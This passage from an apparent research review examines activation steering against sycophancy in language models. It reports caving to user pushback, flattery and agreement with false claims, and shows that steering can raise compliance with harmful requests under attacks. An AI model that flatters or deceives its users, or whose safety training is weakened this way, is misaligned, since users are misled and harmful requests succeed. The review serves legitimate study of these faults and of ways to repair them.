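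It is more useful on hedging, which is listed as uncertainty disclosure. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards uncertainty disclosure made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer includes caveats, while focusing on caveats leads the model to cover less. If subtracting a vector reverses its effects, subtracting the uncertainty vector will make answers more thorough, and subtracting the thoroughness vector will reduce both thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure. Neither would necessarily remove the right caveats, because the score counts both honest doubt and needless hedging.

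In Qwen2.5, the effects of steering on refusal and other safety behaviours largely followed the elaborate-to-terse axis, but in the Gemma models they mostly did not. So a vector that does not affect refusal in one model could easily change it in another.

The clearest side effect of steering against sycophancy is a loss of warmth, reported in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which mainly used Llama 2 7B Chat. Subtracting a sycophancy vector lowered the model's sycophancy score from 85.0% to 46.0%, but also lowered its warmth score from 61.5% to 26.5%. The two vectors point in similar directions, so subtracting one also removes some of the other. Adding a warmth vector at the same time brought warmth back only to 30.0%.

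The team then rewrote the activations in new coordinates, with a separate axis for each trait, and steered both traits again. Warmth reached 42% or 43%, depending on the version, up from 30.0%, but about half of the lost warmth was still missing. Sycophancy was 51.5% in both versions. Ogasawara and colleagues suggest that some warmth is intrinsically tied to sycophancy. If so, no change of coordinates will fully separate them, and a developer has to decide how much warmth to give up.

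### Why inspecting the vectors is not enough

Raj found that the angle between vectors was a poor guide to spillover among seven behaviours, and Ong and colleagues found much the same with 67. Checking a new vector against a library of known ones and rejecting it if it points the same way as something valuable would therefore probably be unreliable, although the warmth result seems to support such a check.

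They fitted a line that predicts each side effect from the cosine similarity of the two vectors, then tested it on behaviours left out of the fit. Similarity explained 6% of the variation in Gemma 3 4B, 1% in Gemma 3 12B and 19% in Qwen2.5. They also tried several adjusted measures, including one that corrects for the vectors all pointing in broadly the same direction. The best result was 23%, which overstates how well these measures predict side effects, because the best measure differed between models and they could identify it only after measuring the side effects.

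The failure is partly mathematical, because the similarity of A to B equals the similarity of B to A, while the side effects can differ by direction, as they do for thoroughness and uncertainty. Among pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign, and any rule based on similarity alone must get one of the two wrong.

Ong and colleagues also tested the most common safety check, which is whether a vector resembles the model's refusal vector. Resemblance had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal, so a developer cannot assume a vector is harmless just because it differs from the refusal vector. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) cites earlier work that did find a relationship. Both results may hold, because the earlier work studied deliberate attempts to break a model's safety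 training, while Ong and colleagues used ordinary borderline requests.

### Forecasting a side effect

Ong and colleagues' alternative is to estimate what a vector becomes after it has passed through a few layers of the network. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary, unsteered replies from each model and recorded the activations at two layers, the one where they would steer and another four or five layers later. From these they learned a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. They also trained a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour, which reads its score from the later activation. The forecast for steering behaviour $i$ with vector $v_i$ is then

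$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

A positive number means that behaviour $j$ should increase, and a negative one that it should decrease. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the steering vector is (1, 0) and the probe for warmth is (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, which suggests that warmth will fall. But if $W$ turns the vector into (0.5, 0.8) by the later layer, the forecast is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, and warmth should rise. The forecast for how steering A affects B can also differ from the forecast for how steering B affects A, because the steered behaviour is represented by a vector and the measured one by a probe.

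Among the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity was right in 66% to 75% of cases, and the difference between the two methods was too small to rule out chance. The new method's advantage was clearer in ranking all the side effects of a vector. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured rankings, against 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Because of measurement noise, even a perfect forecast would reach a correlation of only 0.79 to 0.91.

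The method is worse at finding the largest side effects. That same top tenth of predictions contained only 18% to 23% of them. Listing the behaviours that change most under any steering worked better, but making that list requires about 128,000 steered replies per model. A forecast can help a developer choose which tests to run first, but testing would still be needed to find most of the large side effects.

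The probes seem to cause most of the error. When Ong and colleagues steered the models and gave the probes the true change in activations, the forecasts improved only a little in two models and not at all in the third. This resembles the gap in *AxBench* between detecting a concept and steering towards it.

### Cleaning a vector

Steering towards a harmless trait can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, and two of the proposed repairs target this side effect. The obvious repair is to remove whatever part of the vector lies along the model's refusal direction. Li and Kasneci show that this helps very little and instead learn which direction to remove. Their method, CAST, computes

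$$v^* = v - (r \cdot v)\,r$$

and then stretches $v^*$ to the original length. With $v$ = (3, 4) and $r$ = (0, 1), the subtraction leaves (3, 0), and stretching gives (5, 0). Training adjusts $r$ so that the steered model refuses harmful requests at least as readily as the unsteered one. Two constraints limit the damage: the text must stay close to what the original vector produced on prompts about the trait, and the model must not refuse more harmless requests.

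Vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness were tested under seven kinds of attack. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

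The intended effect became slightly stronger in the two smaller models, perhaps because of the stretching, and fell to an average of 88% of its original size in Qwen2.5 14B. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most about 4 percentage points.

CAST repairs only what its training objective covers. Llama 3.1 still lost between 3.9 and 7.2 points on school mathematics with the cleaned vectors, compared with 3.3 to 6.8 with the originals. Each vector also needs its own run of 90 to 120 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. Li and Kasneci tried to avoid these separate runs by averaging the directions learned for the three traits and removing the average from a sycophancy vector. In Qwen2.5 7B, the original sycophancy vector raised the success rate of attacks by 10.6 points. The shortcut reduced that increase to 4.7 points, while a full run of CAST brought the rate 5.5 points below the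 unsteered model's.

The sycophancy test is weak evidence about disposition removal. Li and Kasneci added the vector rather than subtracting it, and this raised the sycophancy score by less than 0.05 on a ten-point scale. Almost any repair would preserve an effect that small. They subtracted the three main vectors, which usually made the Qwen models safer but often made Llama 3.1 less safe, so subtraction needs its own safety test in each model.

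Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, do not look for a harmful part to cut out. They start from the original vector and adjust it until it satisfies two reference models at once. On ordinary prompts $x$, the activations at a later layer should match those of the steered model, and on harmful prompts $x'$ they should match those of the unsteered model:

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \lVert z_v(x) - z_{\text{steered}}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z_v(x') - z_{\text{unsteered}}(x')\rVert^2$$

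Here $z$ is the activation at the later layer and $\lambda$ sets the relative importance of the second goal. The procedure needs 32 prompts of each kind and finishes in minutes. In Qwen2.5 7B, a corrigibility vector had raised compliance with harmful requests from 28.7% to 45.0%. OPIUM brought compliance back to around the unsteered level and kept the vector's intended effect.

The results were less impressive when Aravindan and colleagues used OPIUM to make a refusal vector more selective. In Qwen2.5 7B, the original vector cut compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut full answers to harmless ones from 56.3% to 38.4%. OPIUM raised full answers to 61.3%, but harmful compliance rose to 27.5%, which undid nearly three quarters of the safety gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, OPIUM reversed half of the safety gain and recovered less than half of the lost answers.

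The same loss function would suit removing flattery, because a developer could target selectivity directly by matching the steered model on mediocre essays and the unsteered model on good ones. Aravindan and colleagues did not try this, and they warn that the method may fail when the wanted and unwanted behaviours are closely entangled, as warmth and sycophancy seem to be. They also have no principled way to choose the layers.

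*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that forcing the Big Five vectors to be at right angles to each other reduced their overlap but substantially weakened steering. The paper's explanation is that the overlapping parts kept the vectors close to activations the model normally produces.

### Limiting the disturbance

CAST and OPIUM both require the developer to name the side effect in advance, which is difficult when a typical vector has more than twenty. A more general approach is to limit the total disturbance. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*. Their method chooses the new activation that reaches the desired alignment with the steering vector while changing other directions as little as possible, and it penalises changes more heavily in directions the model uses heavily. In Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy on six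 benchmarks fell as their measure of disturbance rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, limit the change in the output instead. Their method, MISVO, adds a separate vector at each token position, just before the model converts its activation into scores for possible next tokens. It searches for vectors that increase a reward, such as the score from a model trained on human preferences, and subtracts a penalty for each one:

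$$\text{penalty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{i \sim p}(\delta_i)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change in the score of token $i$, and the variance weights each token by its original probability $p_i$. Suppose two words each have a probability of 50%. A vector that raises both scores by 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so its penalty is 0. A vector that raises the first score by 1 and lowers the second by 1 has a penalty of 0.5. A penalty based on the vector's length could be the same for both. For small changes, the variance penalty closely approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

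On 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, MISVO reached a reward of 9.60 with a divergence of 47.5. The same search without a penalty reached 9.31 with a divergence of 162.2, and a competing method, AISP, reached 9.28 with a divergence of 303.9. Penalising the length of the vectors cut the divergence to 0.92 but lowered the reward to 8.39, below the 8.89 from keeping the best of 256 unsteered replies. MISVO had the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, including one tie.

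Entesari and colleagues did not test sycophancy or any other disposition, and their method does not produce a vector that a developer can reuse. It runs a new search for every prompt, generating at least 256 replies each time. In the tests on human preferences, the same reward model guided the search and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from exploiting that model's mistakes. This would be a particular risk with flattery. If the reward model gives higher scores to agreement, the search will find more agreeable replies, and the penalty will only limit how far they stray from the original.

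## User pushback: whether less caving means less self-correction

When a user objects to an answer, the model should change it only if it was wrong. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that when Laban and colleagues challenged ten models with a bare "are you sure?", the models changed 46% of their answers. That figure doesn't show how much harm the challenge did, because some of the new answers may have been better. A method can also lower this rate just by making a model stubborn. Benchmarks like MMLU can't detect this, because the model answers each question only once.

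*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured caving and self-correction together. Lee gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU and ARC-Challenge to Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B and to OLMo-2 7B. Each model had to pick a letter without reasoning first. The user then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model wrote a free response. Finally, Lee appended "Final answer: (" and compared the probabilities of the four letters, which avoids searching the response for an answer.

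### When pushback raises accuracy

Suppose a model first answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly, corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers after the challenge, and caves on a share $k$ of its right ones. Pushback then repairs $(1-a)c$ of all the answers and spoils $ak$ of them, so accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

With room for a long reply, Qwen3-4B initially answered 66% of MMLU questions correctly ($a$ = 0.66). After pushback, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers ($c$ = 0.432) and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones ($k$ = 0.136). Corrections added 0.34 × 0.432 = 0.147 to its accuracy and caving removed 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.090, so accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. A test that counted only caving would have missed this improvement.

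Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the accuracy at which the gains and losses cancel out:

$$a^* = \frac{c}{c+k}$$

Pushback helps a model whose initial accuracy is below the break-even point and hurts one whose initial accuracy is above it. Qwen3-4B on MMLU had a break-even point of 76% and an initial accuracy of 66%. OLMo-2 on ARC-Challenge had a break-even point of 74.2% and an initial accuracy of 76.6%. It lost 1.2 points after pushback, though the confidence interval for that loss includes zero.

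This arithmetic explains why the same caving rate can lower accuracy on easy questions but not on hard ones. It also sets a floor for the break-even point. If a model met every objection by choosing one of the other three options at random, $k$ would be 1, $c$ would be one third, and the break-even point would be 25%, so pushback would hurt any model that does better than guessing.

### Longer replies reverse the result

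Lee ran the same questions with different limits on the length of the reply.

| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Caving | Self-correction | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
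| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

With 96 tokens, pushback either didn't help the Qwen models or made them slightly worse. With 1,024 tokens, it helped them in all three comparisons, mostly because they corrected more of their mistakes. The caving rate changed much less. The gains for OLMo-2 were too small to rule out chance.

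However, the model gave its first answer without any reasoning, so the long reply was its first chance to reason about the problem. Some of the improvement may come from that chance to reason, and would also have appeared if the user had politely asked the model to explain its answer, but Lee did not run that control. The experiment therefore shows that a short reply limit hides self-correction, but not that the user's objection caused the correction.

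Uncertainty doesn't explain all of the caving. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers it had initially given at least 90% probability.

Apologies are also a poor sign of caving. OLMo-2 opened 80% of its long MMLU replies by conceding to the user, but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. When Lee made it answer the challenge immediately, with no free reply, it never changed its answer, so how much the model appears to cave depends on the test.

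### Steering removes both

Lee built a steering vector from Qwen3-4B's activations just after a user challenged a right answer. The vector is the average activation when the model kept its answer minus the average when it abandoned it, so adding the vector should make the model keep its answer. To save computing time, Lee ran most of the tests without free-form replies, requiring the model to give its final answer letter immediately after the challenge.

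Steering at layer 18 with a strength of 8 cut caving from 6.1% to 0.0%, but also cut self-correction from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy did not change, which the break-even rule explains. About 66% of first answers were right, so pushback had been adding 4.7 points to accuracy through self-correction and removing 4.0 through caving, and the vector eliminated nearly all of both effects. Lee also tried removing the part of the vector that caving and self-correction had in common, but the same trade-off remained.

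The vector did even less in the other models. In Qwen3-8B it lowered caving from 4.8% to 3.2% at best, and random vectors of the same length also moved caving and self-correction together. OLMo-2 never changed an immediate answer, so Lee steered it while it wrote free replies of up to 256 tokens to 300 questions. The vector's effect was indistinguishable from a random vector's.

An obvious improvement is to steer only when the first answer is right. Lee trained a classifier, or gate, to predict this from the model's internal state, and applied the vector only when the gate predicted a right answer. Some versions also pushed the model towards changing its answer when the gate predicted a wrong one. This gained at most 0.4 points of accuracy in Qwen3-4B and 1.0 in Qwen3-8B. A perfect gate, which used the answer key, gained 6.9 and 1.5. The trained gates had an AUROC of 0.81, which was too low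 to capture most of the benefit in Qwen3-4B. In Qwen3-8B, the vector was too weak for even a perfect gate to help much.

Prompting did no better. With a system prompt against changing its answer without a reason, Qwen3-4B's caving fell negligibly, from 7.9% to 7.3%, and its self-correction rose negligibly, from 13.4% to 14.2%. Lee ran this test with 96-token replies, which left the model little room to find a reason.

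These results count against steering a model that must answer immediately, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary conversation. A probe that Lee trained on self-correction also helped to predict caving when replies were short, but not when they were long, so caving and self-correction may be easier to separate once the model can finish its reasoning. The steering experiments that let the model reply freely were too limited to test this.

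### Vectors for sceptical roles

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results with vectors that weren't built for sycophancy. The vectors came from a public library of roles, each vector being the difference between a model's average activations while playing a role and while acting as its usual assistant. Three of the roles were critical ones: Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge. Kelkar and colleagues compared them with a contrastive activation addition (CAA) vector, built from about 2,000 questions with a sycophantic and an honest option. They still tuned the strength of every vector on sycophancy questions.

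The test used 300 philosophical questions. In each, a user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which agrees with the user. Gemma 2 27B picked option A 93% of the time, so the team showed every question with the answers in both orders. Their main measure was the natural log of the ratio of the agreeing answer's probability to the other answer's. Qwen 3 32B began at 3.00, which makes agreement about 20 times as likely as disagreement. The CAA vector lowered the log ratio by 1.97, leaving agreement 2.8 times as likely.

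| Vector | Gemma: log ratio | Gemma: agreement (points) | Qwen: log ratio | Qwen: agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, at the roles' strength | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three role vectors achieved 68% of CAA's reduction in the log ratio on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. The Gemma result is more convincing despite the lower percentage, because random vectors had little effect on that model. On Qwen, random vectors produced a good part of the same reduction, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. The Judge vector also shifted Qwen's probabilities a lot but changed few of its choices.

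The role names did not reliably predict the effect of steering. Steering towards the Scientist and Contrarian roles reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen it was steering away from them that reduced it.

An earlier abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate* claimed that the role vectors, unlike CAA, kept the model accurate when the user was correct. The revised paper withdraws that contrast. The team first used a keyword search to score Qwen's replies to eight true and eight false claims, which gave CAA 9 out of 16, Skeptic 13 and Judge 14. The search had counted a reply that plainly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging. When an AI reviewer read the replies, CAA, Skeptic and Judge all scored 16, the same as the unsteered model. Devil's Advocate scored 13, with three replies too unclear to grade. Because the test used only sixteen easy claims, it can show little beyond whether a model contradicts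 everything.

These results are compatible with Lee's. In Kelkar and colleagues' study, users gave their opinion at the start, so the model had no earlier answer to abandon or correct, and contested questions in philosophy have no answer key. The study measured a behaviour related to caving but could not measure self-correction. Lee's vector would also have looked excellent if it had been scored only on caving. A model in a sceptical role might doubt its own answers as readily as the user's, which would increase both self-correction and caving. Testing the role vectors with Lee's protocol would show how they affect each.

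### When the user is right

Buchan found that steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct against sycophancy also lowers its agreement with correct facts, though by much less than it lowers sycophantic agreement. The gap between the two reductions was 75 percentage points with the real vector and 7 with a random one, so general disruption is unlikely to explain it.

The size of the effect was also predictable. Buchan measured how often the unsteered model agreed with each side of a topic and used the lower of the two rates as a score. The score is high if the model agrees both that "cats are better pets than dogs" and that the reverse is true, and close to zero if it consistently agrees with only one side. It correlated at 0.88 with how far steering lowered agreement, and at 0.84 on 12 new topics. Before building a vector, a developer could use this score to estimate which opinions the vector will move.

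The model's activations differed between sycophantic and factual agreement, but the steering vector overlapped almost equally with the regions that represented each. Finding this difference therefore did not give Buchan a way to change one kind of agreement without affecting the other.

Those tests used a prompt that cast the model as a friend in a casual conversation and asked for its genuine opinion. Buchan then tried a neutral prompt and one that addressed the model as an expert, steering at half the main experiment's strength. The table shows how often the model agreed.

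| Prompt | Sycophantic topics, unsteered | Steered | Correct facts, unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93% | 41% | 100% | 97% |
| Neutral | 5% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Expert | 2% | 2% | 100% | 93% |

Removing the friend role from the prompt lowered sycophantic agreement much more than steering did, and agreement with correct facts stayed at 100%. But the friend prompt had produced most of the sycophancy, so the result doesn't clearly favor prompting. With the neutral prompt, the model also endorsed neither cats nor dogs, so it may have been hedging instead of agreeing. The figures come from only three topics of each kind, with ten replies per statement.

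The steered results are more worrying. Buchan built the vector under the friend prompt, where it barely affected the model's agreement with correct facts. Under the neutral prompt, which is closer to how most people use a chatbot, the same vector at the same strength made the model stop agreeing with 30% of them.

### A score that stubbornness cannot improve

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a model by the rate at which it updates on relevant information minus the rate at which it follows unsupported pressure. A model that never changes its answer scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one that always gives in scores 100 − 100 = 0. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026), which compared assistants, also found that being willing to update is not enough.

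The same subtraction, self-correction minus caving, can be applied to Lee's results. Steering Qwen3-4B lowered the difference from 7.7 points to 1.5, while allowing the model longer replies on MMLU raised it from 3.9 to 29.6. By this measure, steering made the model worse, even though the model stopped caving.

A developer needs the separate rates as well as the score, because 50 − 30 and 20 − 0 give the same score. For any method, including prompting and fine-tuning, the developer should test the model before and after the change on four kinds of case: objections to right answers, objections to wrong answers, good evidence against wrong answers, and correct statements from the user. The model should cave less often on the first kind and still correct itself, accept evidence and agree with correct users on the other three. The tests should also give the model enough room to finish its replies.

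### Prompts that make a model less open to evidence

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, applied part of this test to prompts. They compared how often a model adopts an answer when the user suggests it and when a credible source, such as a textbook or an expert, does. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted the credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A ranking by sycophancy alone would favour Opus 5 without showing this drawback.

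Anti-sycophancy prompts had a similar effect within a single model. The more a prompt reduced agreement with the user, the more it tended to reduce agreement with credible sources, with a correlation of 0.87 across four frontier models. In two smaller models, where the team also tested steering, the correlation was 0.90. These correlations don't show that the two reductions are equally large.

The team also tried pruning the model by setting 1,000 of its billions of weights to zero. They chose weights that supported sycophantic answers but contributed little to ordinary ones. The table shows how often the models gave up a right answer when the user objected, either by naming a wrong answer or by questioning the right one. It also shows accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

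| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: caving | MMLU | TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B: caving | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 57.0% | 62.4% | 38.1% | 67.9% | 39.6% |
| Gentle prompt | 25.1% | 35.9% | 37.2% | 31.9% | 57.7% | 22.4% |
| Firm prompt | 46.7% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 35.7% | 52.4% | 20.4% |
| Steering | 83.2% | 45.0% | 21.6% | 33.3% | 66.1% | 36.2% |
| Pruning | 48.6% | 57.7% | 61.6% | 14.8% | 64.3% | 40.2% |

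The gentle prompt asked the model to consider whether a claim was correct before agreeing. The firm one told it not to change its answer merely because the user pushed back. In Llama, the gentle prompt reduced caving much more than the firm one, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 21 points, so prompting does not always do as little damage as it did in SteerScope. Perhaps the models began to argue with exam questions that contained no user claim, though Shapira and colleagues did not test this. *SWAY* (2026) found that an explicit instruction against sycophancy can increase it. Asking the model to reason through a counterfactual worked better and left the model responsive to real evidence.

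Pruning preserved general abilities best, but it also made the models less responsive to good information. Shapira and colleagues measured how much a suggestion changed the log-odds of the suggested answer. In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of a user's wrong suggestion from 5.59 to 3.63 and the effect of a credible source's correct suggestion from 6.14 to 2.86, so the useful influence fell more than the harmful one. Pruning was more selective in Qwen, where the effect of the user's wrong suggestion fell from 16.37 to 9.42 and that of the source's correct one fell from 24.86 to 18.72.

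When the team repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, 30% to 39% of the chosen weights matched the original selection. For a selection based on factual recall, the overlap was about 1%. Caving and useful updating therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights, though most differ.

### Fine-tuning for both at once

Training can target the distinction directly, because the developer can include examples of both behaviours. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, did this with DPO on four models and four sets of questions. One training set taught the model to keep a right answer when the user insisted on a wrong one. Another taught it to correct a wrong answer when the user supplied a reference note. These are the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, after training on the first set alone or on both:

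| Questions | Caving, first set | Updating, first set | Caving, both sets | Updating, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (fact-checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training only against caving made the model resist evidence on fact-checking and mathematics, and on fact-checking the loss was larger than the gain. Training on both sets fixed this in three of the four cases. Across all four models, it improved both behaviours in 9 of 16 cases. This is a better record than steering has in any of the studies here that measured both, though Ma and colleagues stress the seven cases where training on both sets fell short.

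Training a model against a fault it barely has can make the fault worse. Qwen3-8B caved only 17% of the time before it was trained against caving, and afterward it caved more often on all four sets of questions. Ma and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and found the same trade-off.

Their steering experiment used separate vectors for pressure and evidence. They counted a setting as selective if updating improved by any amount and caving did not rise. Making the two vectors perpendicular raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36, but some of the gains were only about one point. They tested steering only on TruthfulQA.

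Ma and colleagues attribute the trade-off partly to the similarity of the two vectors, which usually had a cosine similarity of around 0.6. This is weak evidence because both vectors come from comparing a conversation that has a second message with one that does not, so they would probably be similar anyway. Lee withdrew a similar measurement of 0.785 after finding that shuffled labels gave values between 0.6 and 0.9.

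### Steering attention to particular words

He and colleagues offer the best evidence that a method can reduce pressure-following and improve updating together. Their method, SPAE, first asks the model to quote the parts of the input that contain user pressure and those that contain relevant information. While the model writes its answer, SPAE then reduces the attention that goes to the pressure and increases the attention that goes to the information. If the pressure receives a share $s$ of the attention, multiplying its weight by $\alpha$ changes that share to

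$$s' = \frac{\alpha s}{1 - (1-\alpha)s}$$

With $s = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, the share falls to 0.12 / 0.72, or about 17%. The model still processes the user's claim but gives it less weight.

In Qwen3.5-9B, SPAE lowered the rate of following pressure from 24.5% to 6.0% and raised updating from 50.5% to 60.2%. A CAA vector made the same model follow pressure more often (32.1%) and left updating almost unchanged. When SPAE blocked attention to the pressure completely, pressure-following fell to 1.9%, but accuracy on cases where the user's claim was correct also fell, from 97.3% to 92.9%.

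He and colleagues also tested conversations in which the pressure or information arrived after the model's first answer. Averaged over five models, the score for updating minus pressure-following was 22.8 with no intervention, 22.6 with steered attention heads, and 25.6 with perpendicular vectors like those of Ma and colleagues. A one-paragraph system prompt explaining the difference between information and unsupported claims did much better than either kind of steering, at 44.8, and SPAE reached 53.6.

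The benchmark includes only questions that the model first answered correctly, so it doesn't measure self-correction after a bare "are you sure?". It also counts an answer as a success if it follows the supplied text, even when He and colleagues deliberately made that text false. This is a reasonable test of whether a model uses its input, but it rewards trusting anything that looks like a source. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that objections with citations caused the most changes from right answers to wrong ones, while simple objections produced the most corrections. A model that has learned to ignore insistence and follow documents would still be easy to mislead with a fake reference.

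## Several kinds of sycophancy, several directions

Sycophancy includes caving to objections, flattery and agreeing with false claims. If a network produces all three in the same way, a single steering vector could reduce them all. If it produces them separately, a developer could remove one and leave the others in place.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether sycophancy is one disposition or several. They compared sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and sycophantic praise (flattering the user, whatever the answer). If a user thinks that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model replies "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5", the reply shows both kinds of sycophancy.

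### Separating agreement from praise

The team built nine datasets, one of arithmetic and eight of simple facts such as which country a city is in. They kept only questions the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time when asked neutrally, to rule out ignorance. They then varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained praise. They introduced the user as a mathematics professor so that praising them as brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 would clearly be excessive.

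The direction for each behaviour was a difference of mean activations at the end of the reply. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 in all layers. Four other models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

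This suggests that the network first represents agreement in general and only later distinguishes the two kinds. But by the end of the reply, the network has processed a statement like "18 − 12 = 5", which it represents as false if it can produce the correct answer. The difference between the two directions may therefore partly reflect the difference between false and true statements. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

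### Steering one behaviour at a time

The team then steered with each vector and measured all three behaviours. The table shows the average change in the steered behaviour, in percentage points, followed by the largest change in either of the other two. The averages cover every layer, including many where steering did little.

| Steered behaviour | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
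| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The experiment could hardly have shown a link between the two kinds of agreement, although these figures look very selective. The models knew the answers, so they already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore added the sycophantic vector and subtracted the genuine one. The results would look much the same if the network had only a single direction for agreement. Adding it would increase agreement only with false claims, because agreement with true claims was already at its maximum. Subtracting it would mainly reduce agreement with true claims, because agreement with false ones was already near zero.

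The evidence that praise is separate doesn't have this problem, though the measure of praise was crude. The model completed the phrase "you are" with an adjective and a classifier scored the result, which is very different from testing whether the model writes a gushing review of a weak essay.

A harder test, based on TruthfulQA, gives better evidence about agreement. Without the filter for known answers, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its replies and with true claims in 6.2%. Adding the sycophantic vector raised agreement with misinformation by 2.9 points and agreement with true claims by 0.1. Adding the genuine vector raised them by 0.9 and 2.9 points, respectively. The two vectors mostly affected different kinds of agreement, which is hard to explain with a single agreement direction.

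This was also the only test of removing sycophantic agreement. Subtracting its vector lowered agreement with misinformation from 49.8% to 45.3%, a relative drop of about 9%. Genuine agreement fell by 0.2 points, a relative drop of about 3%. The subtraction was fairly selective, but it left most of the sycophancy in place.

When users pressed a false belief over several turns, adding the sycophantic vector made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier on average. The genuine vector had a thirteenth of that effect. But the two vectors increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10).

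Panickssery and colleagues could steer "sycophancy" with one vector, which is possible even if these behaviours are separate. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a difference-of-means vector built from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour, so it changes several of them at once. That may also be why Buchan's vector reduced agreement with correct facts.

### Facts and opinions

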